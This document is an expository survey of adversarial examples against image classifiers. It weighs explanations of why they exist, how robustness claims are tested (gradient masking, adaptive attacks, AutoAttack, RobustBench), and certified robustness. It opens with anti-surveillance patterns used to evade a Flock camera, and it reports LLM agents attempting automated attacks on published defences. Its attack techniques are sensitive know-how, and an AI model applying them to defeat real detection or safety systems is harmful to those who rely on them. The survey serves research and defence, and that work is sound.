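Bill Swearingen, the security specialist who founded the 2026 noRecognition project, wants to use such attacks rather than measure them. He told Wilmore (2026), in *No Recognition*, that he wants to give people power back against surveillance. He designs clothing patterns intended to confuse software that detects people and faces or recognises individuals. Fast Company Middle East reports that the clothing brand promises patterns that can confuse 11 computer vision models.

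According to Bitdefender, a security company, Swearingen's system generates a pattern, tests it against detection software, and adjusts it whenever the software still spots it. The search took 31 million attempts. In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, he covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose products log passing vehicles. Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing. Swearingen said the wheels had been a challenge.

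TechSpot describes this as the project's first public test, and the claim that it proved the pattern effective comes from Swearingen himself. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that his material contains little about how the patterns work, and Paganini's *Project noRecognition* (2026) reports significant gaps between simulation and real-world use. One demonstration cannot establish a success rate, especially since Wang and colleagues found that results varied widely between systems. A stronger test would be to drive the same car past several cameras many times, with and without the wrap, at different distances and in different light.

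The project does support one of Gilmer and colleagues' premises. A car covered in a computer-generated pattern is conspicuous, but its driver has no reason to mind if people notice the car, as long as the software does not detect it.

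## Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues, who found the first nearly invisible perturbations that fool classifiers, offered little more than an analogy to explain why they work. They suggested that adversarial examples might be spread among ordinary images like rational numbers among the real numbers, so rare that a random test never hits one, yet close to every image.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a classifier that fits this analogy. It sorts numbers into positive and negative but misclassifies every rational number. A random real number is practically certain to be irrational, so the classifier would pass any random test, even though every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. The analogy does not explain why training a network would produce such a strange rule.

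### Networks that are too linear

Before 2014, people tended to attribute adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that these examples arise because networks are too linear. Their first premise is that tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in a linear score if each has the right sign, and the total grows with the number of pixels. Their second is that neural networks behave almost linearly, because designers choose units that do so to make training easier.

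"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes adversarial examples to networks behaving too linearly. Part of its evidence is the success of the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear. The paper also reports moving an MNIST digit further along the signed gradient by increasing the step size ε. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions of input space, rather than being scattered finely through it like the rational numbers among the reals.

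The linear explanation would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier learned from that data, they should make similar mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a maxout network and tested them on a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to patterns it has learned. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both misclassified an example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

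The RBF network also mislabelled 55.4% of images altered with ε = 0.25, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images. This fits the idea that less linear models resist adversarial examples better. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and every deeper model that Goodfellow and colleagues made nonlinear enough to resist adversarial examples had a high error rate on its training images.

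Tanay and Griffin object that the argument about dimensions ignores the clean image's linear score, which grows along with the change a perturbation makes to it. With 50 times as many pixels, both are about 50 times as large. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. To fool the classifier on 99% of the digits, they needed a root-mean-square change of about 42 brightness levels per pixel at the small size and 40 at the large one.

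They also constructed a classification problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and weight all the pixels on the right about equally. An attacker can change its prediction only by turning the right half grey, which a person would notice. Linearity is therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

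One explanation is that real images occupy a thin part of the space of possible images, and a decision boundary can run close to that part without harming accuracy. Suppose every training input has x₁ equal to 1 or −1, depending on its class, and x₂ equal to 0. A classifier that checks the sign of x₁ has its boundary at a distance of 1 from every input. One that checks the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ labels every input the same way as the first classifier, but its boundary is only about 0.1 away. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), researchers deliberately tilted the boundary of an MNIST classifier. The more they tilted it, the more vulnerable the classifier became, while its performance on clean digits stayed the same.

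*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tests the premise that deep networks are locally linear. A network of rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, but its slope changes from one region to the next. If a strict version of the linear explanation were true, a clean image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In the tests, many regions lay between them, and the signed gradient direction crossed more regions than a random direction.

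The paper concludes that this disproves the explanation's basic assumption. A looser version can still hold, because a line made of many short pieces can be almost straight. But single signed steps often overshoot on real networks, so even the looser version is only roughly true.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They use "feature" for any number computed from an image, such as how furry it looks, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

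E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small adversarial perturbation can make it indicate the wrong one. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not discourage a classifier from using such features.

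A two-number version of their theoretical model shows how much easier this makes a classifier to fool. Suppose both numbers are normally distributed. The first averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 84% of the time, and an attacker has to move an average input by 1 to change its label. The most accurate classifier gives the second number 40 times as much weight as the first. It is right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker only has to move an average input by 0.125. The boundary has tilted here too, but it did so because the second number helps identify the class.

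To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on labelled photographs.
2. Pick a target class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule that gives all photographs of one class the same target.
3. Use targeted PGD to make the network assign the photograph to the target class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
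4. Label the altered photograph with its target class. To a person, the label now looks wrong.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on clean photographs with their correct labels.

They repeated it with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine larger ones such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
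|---|---|---|
| original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets make the experiment harder. If every cat carries the label "deer", a network that learns from the visible animals will call clean cats "deer" and score close to zero. The new network still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in clean photographs of the target class. (Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes in Restricted ImageNet, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% there. That doesn't explain the results, because the new labels gave the network no reason to favour "dog".)

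The converse experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, Ilyas and colleagues picked another at random and altered it until an adversarially trained network gave both nearly the same representation in its last layer before the logits. They gave the altered photograph the first one's label and trained a new network on these images with standard training. As a control, they repeated the procedure using representations from a network that had also been trained in the standard way.

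| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 of 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images made the network much more robust, and its accuracy against perturbations of size 0.25 held up under attacks of up to 2,500 steps. But the network was still far less robust than one trained adversarially. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to differences between the rebuilt images and real photographs.

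The journal *Distill* published replies in 2019, and Ilyas and colleagues discuss several of them in their paper. Gabriel Goh tested whether the perturbations had also slightly strengthened visible features of the target class. He found that this leakage could explain a small amount of the accuracy with random targets. It does not explain the result with fixed targets well, because the visible features there point to the wrong class.

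Preetum Nakkiran produced adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify clean images. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit faults specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples.

A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), questions whether these patterns are useful. Ilyas and colleagues extracted them with classifiers trained on labelled images and tested them on other classifiers trained the same way. Their experiments do not show whether the patterns would also be useful to a network trained differently.

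### Whether robust classifiers see what people see

A study by Reznik and colleagues is evidence that non-robust features are not the only difference between networks and people. If they were, a classifier that didn't use them should sort images as people do, but the four adversarially trained classifiers in the study matched people's choices only about half the time.

Ten people judged each of the study's computer-generated pictures. The four classifiers did no better on the pictures that all ten people agreed on, matching their judgment 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

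The 17 robust classifiers not used to make the pictures agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. Those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. Pairs of these classifiers agreed with each other on an average of 67.2% of the pictures, about as often as they agreed with a person.

This does not refute the experiments on non-robust features. Training against perturbations of up to 4/255 discourages a classifier from using features that such perturbations can reverse, but only near the training photographs, and the generated pictures could be far from any photograph. The study does rule out the stronger claim that the features left after adversarial training are the ones people use.

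### Geometry in many dimensions

Some researchers have argued that no classifier of high-dimensional inputs can avoid adversarial examples, whatever features it uses. Their argument, like the theorem on targeted attacks, relies on concentration of measure.

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, the northern hemisphere and a strip 0.1 wide below the equator cover 55% of the surface. In 1,000 dimensions, they cover at least 99.6%. The squares of a point's 1,000 coordinates must add up to 1, so each coordinate, including the distance above or below the equator, is typically only about 0.03 in size, and nearly every point is close to the equator. Of all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere gains the least area from adding a strip of this width around its edge, so any region of that size lies within 0.1 of nearly every point.

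Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, apply this to classifiers. Take a class whose label the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. The images with other labels then fill at least half the space, so nearly every image is close to one of them. For images with values between 0 and 1, the chance that a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε is at least

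1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest probability density of the class's images, which is 1 if those images are spread evenly over all possible images. (The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.) With U = 1 and ε = 1, the chance is at least 99.3%. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an ordinary ImageNet input, changes each value by about two-thirds of a brightness level. The result does not depend on the classifier's architecture, its training or the shape of its boundaries.

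A related argument starts from the classifier's errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial data set of points on two concentric spheres. They proved an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest error at a given error rate, and the networks they trained came close to that limit. On such data, a classifier must make almost no errors for the nearest one to be far from a typical point. On a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, errors covering 1% of the surface lie within about 0.07 of a typical point even if they are all packed into one round cap, while two random points are about 1.4 apart.

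Photographs are not spread over the space of possible images in this way. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that each class in their data fits into a box so small that U becomes enormous and the bound guarantees nothing. The problem gets worse at higher resolutions. For photographs of seeds, the average box shrank from a volume of exp(−0.80n) at 32 × 32 pixels to exp(−2.91n) at 96 × 96, where n is the number of values in the image. The paper also cites a proof by Pal and colleagues that robust classifiers can exist if each class is confined to a small enough volume and the classes are far enough apart, but nobody has a practical way to check the distances between classes of real photographs.

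There is also direct evidence that the bound does not fully explain adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues point out that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image sets. Small perturbations also hardly change how people classify photographs. Shafahi and colleagues themselves attribute vulnerability mainly to the distribution of the data rather than the number of dimensions.

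### What happens at higher resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues nevertheless found that higher resolution makes classifiers easier to fool. They trained 192 networks for the tests described earlier. The table gives the mean squared error at which untargeted attacks succeeded on 90% of the images, for the most robust network at each resolution, usually an adversarially trained one. Each ℓ2 length in the table is the square root of the product of this error and the number of values in an image.

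| Images | Error at 64 × 64 | Error at 400 × 400 | Reduction | ℓ2 length at 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 times | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 times | 0.9 | 1.3 |

In the larger images, the change per value is smaller, but the total length of the perturbation is greater. These images have 39 times as many values, so the mean squared error would have fallen by a factor of 39 if the necessary length had stayed constant, as the bound would suggest for a fixed U. The error fell by less than that. It would not have fallen at all if the necessary change per value had stayed constant, as it nearly did for Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers.

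Adversarial training can't fully explain the trend, since the error for an undefended ResNet-50 on Food-30 also fell by a factor of about 8. The error can also fall without the network itself receiving more inputs. The classifiers built on CLIP resize every image to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, yet the error for the undefended ones fell by a factor of 6.5 on Food-30 and 26 on ResynthDB.

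Non-robust features could produce the same trend, because a sharper photograph contains fine detail that a smaller version lacks. The largest reduction in the table was on ResynthDB, where the classifier identifies which image generator made a picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger where classification relies on weak cues. They leave open whether the cause is geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks.

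### Telling the explanations apart

The relabelling experiment counts against boundary tilting as a complete explanation. If perturbations only followed directions in which real images hardly vary, they would carry no information about the target class, and the new network would have learned nothing from them. Nakkiran's examples, however, are what we would expect if perturbations followed such directions.

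The linear explanation is compatible with the relabelling result. A linear classifier learns its weights from the data, so a perturbation that follows those weights can also carry information about the classes. The two explanations make different predictions about robustness. If linearity is the main cause, a less linear network trained on the same images should resist adversarial examples better, whereas if non-robust features are the main cause, the same kind of network should resist them better when trained on different images. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 images support the second prediction. The evidence for the first is weaker. RBF networks fit it, but Ilyas and colleagues cite work in which less linear classifiers were no more robust.

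Transfer is hard to explain by geometry alone. The bound applies to each classifier separately, so it doesn't explain why two networks should fail on the same altered image, let alone give it the same wrong label. Shared features can explain both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images they had relabelled with fixed targets. Adversarial examples from the original network more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from those images. Five architectures is a small sample, but the shared-features explanation predicted this result, and the test could have contradicted it. Targeted transfer was rare in early ImageNet tests partly because attackers stopped too soon, so its rarity is weaker evidence against shared features than it first seemed.

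The resolution experiments changed the number of pixels and the amount of detail together. To separate them, researchers could enlarge 64 × 64 photographs to 400 × 400 by interpolation, which adds pixels without adding detail, and train new networks on the result. If fine detail is responsible for the trend, the mean squared error needed to fool these networks should stay close to its value at 64 × 64. If the number of dimensions is responsible, the error should fall about as much as it did for real 400 × 400 photographs. Shafahi and colleagues tried something similar with MNIST, copying each pixel into a block of identical ones, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the setting too simple to be conclusive.

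## How a claim of robustness is tested

Researchers can measure how well a classifier resists adversarial examples without agreeing on why they exist, but each measurement applies to only one threat model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly but none under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The leading network labels 73.71% correctly at that budget. This figure doesn't show how well the network would perform against a patch, a rotation or a budget of 16/255.

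A claim of robustness covers every perturbation within the budget, but an attack tries only a few of them, so better attacks can only lower the measured robust accuracy. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, give a good illustration. They compared add-on modules that rescale or suppress a network's internal signals, including their own, A3, and an older one, CAS. These are the accuracies of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with and without the modules:

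| Network | Clean | One signed step | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training alone | 85.0% | 57.0% | 49.1% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
| with CAS | 82.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 43.4% |
| with A3 | 84.4% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

A3 adds 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. CAS seems to help slightly under PGD but does slight harm under AutoAttack.

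### Gradient masking

Many defences stop an attack by spoiling the gradient it follows, while the adversarial examples remain where they were. This is gradient masking, and defensive distillation is the classic case. Papernot and colleagues proposed it in 2015. It trains two networks with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The first network learns from the ordinary labels at temperature T. The second learns from the first network's probabilities at the same temperature, and T is set back to 1 when the second network is used.

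Suppose T is 100 and there are two classes. For the network to be 99.3% confident during training, the logits must differ by 500, which becomes 5 after division by T. When T returns to 1, the less likely class has a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of cross-entropy is then also zero, so the attack stalls.

Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the logits directly, succeeded on every image for both distilled and undistilled networks. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T, as in training, would also restore a usable gradient, so the defence mostly changed the scale of the logits.

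In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on masking. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. They dealt with three kinds of obstacle:

- Some defences process the image in a way that has no useful derivative. Rounding each pixel to the nearest tenth, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the real rounding forwards but pretends on the way back that its slope is 1, which is reasonable because the output is close to the input. The paper named this trick backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
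- Some defences change the image or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in the attack that produced the adversarial turtle.
- Some defences clean the image through a long chain of computations, along which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The attacker replaces the chain with a simpler approximation or searches over different variables.

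Attacks like these, designed for a particular defence, are called adaptive attacks. The problem persisted after 2018. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews two results from 2025. One is that defences which clean images with a diffusion model fail once the attacker computes the gradient correctly and takes enough random samples. The other is that TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some settings.

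### Warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed results that should make a reader suspicious, all of which show an attack doing worse than another it ought to match or beat.

- A single step succeeds more often than many small steps with the same budget.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
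- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The absence of these signs is no proof of robustness, since all the attacks may have failed for the same reason.

### Does reinforcement learning make classifiers robust?

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label, half the time at random and otherwise according to its own probabilities, and the training reinforces the choice if it was right. These are the results for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10:

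| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| images made on the ordinary network, same budget | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| AutoAttack | 11.6% | 12.0% |

(The clean accuracies come from the PGD tests, and the AutoAttack runs used separately reported networks with nearly the same ones.)

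The second and third rows show that a black-box attack was far more effective than a white-box one. Another warning sign is that raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 2 lowered the new network's accuracy under PGD only from 71.2% to 69.1%.

The PGD attack itself also looks weak. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, it left the ordinary network with 74.9% accuracy, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues kept 4.5% at the same budget. At a budget of 7, fourteen times the usual one, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.1% and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 28.5%. Zou and colleagues attribute the ordinary ResNet's score to its architecture. A failing attack seems more likely, since adversarial training should not make a network easier to fool.

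The attack's steps may have been too long. Each had a length of 0.3, more than half the usual budget. On the network trained by reinforcement learning, successive gradients tended to point in slightly opposite directions (a cosine of about −0.2, against 0.8 for the ordinary network), as they would if the attack kept jumping back and forth across a peak in the loss. Under AutoAttack's version of PGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls, the two networks scored 16.7% and 15.4%.

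Zou and colleagues similarly conclude that reinforcement learning on its own hides adversarial examples without removing them. They recommend combining it with adversarial training, which gave 32.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 19.6% for adversarial training alone. That is a real difference on a strong test, but the reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 passes through the data and the ordinary training for 100. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 the gain shrank to about one point, and clean accuracy fell by 7 and 12 points. The combined network also still shows the black-box sign, since PGD on the network itself left 46.9% accuracy, whereas images made on the other adversarially trained network left 22.6%.

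### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. Mądry and colleagues posed it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights θ: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer part is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep even that loss small. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights on the altered images with the perturbations held fixed. Each update changes the network, so the next batch needs new perturbations.

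Adversarial training with ten PGD steps, as Gonçalves and colleagues used, takes eleven gradient calculations per update instead of one. Single-step versions need far fewer, but a network trained with them can learn to resist only single-step attacks, which is another way of masking the gradient.

The TRADES loss has two terms. One rewards correct answers on clean images, and the other, multiplied by a constant β, penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and its altered version. A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. On RobustBench, the TRADES network has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for the original network of Mądry and colleagues.

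The protection weakens quickly when perturbations exceed the size used in training. Zou and colleagues trained one network, without reinforcement learning, on perturbations of 3/255. Under ℓ∞ PGD, its accuracy was 77.6% at 2/255, 58.6% at 4/255, 25.1% at 8/255 and 1.4% at 16/255. Other kinds of change can do even more damage. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine types of attack and 20 strengths, in which the models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging combination.

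### AutoAttack's four parts

Anyone can make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, removes most of the tuning by running four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is an untargeted PGD attack on cross-entropy that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-T is a targeted version with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
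- FAB-T is the targeted version of FAB, the relative of DeepFool.
- Square Attack is the random search that uses only scores, so masking does not stop it.

An image counts as robustly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Talluri reports that the original test, on more than 50 defended models, found lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

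In its untargeted form, the DLR loss is

−( z(y) − the largest z(k) among all k ≠ y ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

where z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. Like the ratio of gaps that might get around Random Logit Scaling, it does not depend on the scale of the logits, so inflated logits like those of a distilled network make no difference. The targeted form replaces the largest wrong logit with that of the target class and changes the denominator slightly.

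A targeted attack can find errors that an untargeted one misses, because an untargeted attack tends to pursue whichever wrong class is easiest to approach from the current input, and that class may be unreachable within the allowed perturbation. Suppose the attacker controls one number u between −1 and 1, and the correct class leads class A by 1 − 0.9u and class B by 3 + 3.5u. On the clean image, where u = 0, class A is closer, and an untargeted attack using either cross-entropy or the margin as its loss raises u. The attack fails because the correct class still leads A by 0.1 at u = 1. An attack targeting B lowers u instead and succeeds, because the lead over B is −0.5 at u = −1. An untargeted attack could also have found this error from a random start, but a few random starts cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions.

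Zou and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, without reinforcement learning, kept 24.9% accuracy after the untargeted attack APGD-CE and 21.8% after the targeted attack APGD-T. The targeted attack therefore caused misclassification of about 3% of the test images that were still classified correctly after the untargeted one, although the change of loss may explain part of the difference. FAB-T did not reduce accuracy further, and Square Attack reduced it by another 2.2 points.

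### The leaderboard and its corrections

AutoAttack runs the same way on every defence, so it is not adaptive. RobustBench's home page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, defends this choice by saying that adaptive tests take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. The project instead restricts entries, which should have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation while classifying. When someone has found a better attack on a network, the leaderboard lists the lower figure as its "best known" robust accuracy.

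Those corrections matter most for add-ons to networks that were already robust. MeanSparse, for example, replaces small deviations of an internal signal from its average with the average itself, which removes the gradient there. The table compares add-ons with the networks underneath them, using RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10 and RobustBench's for CIFAR-100:

| Add-on and data set | Network alone | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known |
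|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (leading network) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (another network) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the add-on appears to help under AutoAttack but loses its advantage under a better attack. BPDA removed MeanSparse's advantage. Transferring adversarial images from the underlying network was enough to remove the Neural ODE block's advantage, another case of a black-box attack beating white-box ones.

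The leader in the CIFAR-10 ranking as of April 2026 is therefore the plain network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes a top entry from RobustBench, a Swin-L network with MeanSparse that has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Given what happened on both CIFAR sets, I expect an adaptive attack to lower the robust accuracy.

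The best robust accuracy among CIFAR-10 entries rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 65.87% in 2020, but progress then slowed, and it reached 73.71% only in 2024. The leading network trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. A related network trained on the same images, with less than a quarter of the weights, reached 71.59%.

The paper that presented these two networks, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), fitted curves for how robust accuracy changes with model size, data and computing power, and the curves level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people the images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy under attack would level off near 90% too, because some altered images no longer fit their original labels. The human test was small and the curves extend far beyond any network trained so far,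 so 90% is a rough estimate. But if the labels are wrong for some of these images, a network could only get a perfect score at 8/255 by misclassifying them.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on defences rarely mention how accurate an undefended network would have been. Bunzel worked this out for 186 RobustBench entries, comparing each with the best ordinary classifier on record and, where a figure existed, with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

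| Data set and budget | Against the best ordinary classifier | Against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The right-hand column is the fairer measure of how much the defence itself reduces accuracy, though for CIFAR-100 it is based on only ten networks. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier, CoCa, was trained on billions of additional images, even though Bunzel's source lists it among the models without extra data. Some loss of accuracy is expected if non-robust features help a classifier find the right label, as Ilyas and colleagues argue.

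The ImageNet entries have an average robust accuracy of 46.7%, while an ordinary network's is close to zero. Under Goodfellow's rule for deciding whether a defence is worth having, that gain justifies losing 8.5 points of clean accuracy only if attackers supply more than 8.5/(8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%, of the images. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are.

### Automating the attacks

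Writing adaptive attacks takes expert time, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 diverse defences with public code, and got the defences from 46 papers to run, in 51 versions. They added 24 defences from a self-study course that had been rewritten to make them easy to analyse. For each defence, an agent received the paper and the code and had to produce adversarial images.

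An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course versions. Giving an agent the published attack on a defence did not help much. Much of the difficulty seems to have come from messy research code. These agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, and language models have improved so much since that the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

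Talluri's AUTO-ART combines more than 50 attacks with a quick check for gradient masking. He reports that the check was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked defences it missed. For the ten models he tested, which are not the strongest known, robustness against the worst kind of perturbation was 23.5 points lower than average robustness over several kinds.

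### Proof instead of testing

Certifying robustness means proving that no counterexample exists within a given distance, rather than searching for one. One method, randomised smoothing, works with any classifier in the form Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave it in 2019. It makes many copies of the image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and returns the class that the classifier picks most often.

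Suppose the top class comes up with a probability of at least p, and every other class with a probability of at most q. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If we know only that the other classes share the remaining probability, q is 1 − p and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

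With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The worst case for a given p is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. For noise to land on the correct side of that boundary 90% of the time, the image must be 1.28σ away from it, so a perturbation has to cover that distance before the top class loses its majority.

The guarantee is modest in ℓ∞ terms. A radius of 0.64 covers every perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 2.9 brightness levels on a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.4 levels on an ordinary ImageNet input. The exact value of p is also unknowable. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. Adding more noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

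Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation within the budget will change the label. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Spread evenly across the image, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel's color values by about a third of a level on the 0–255 scale.

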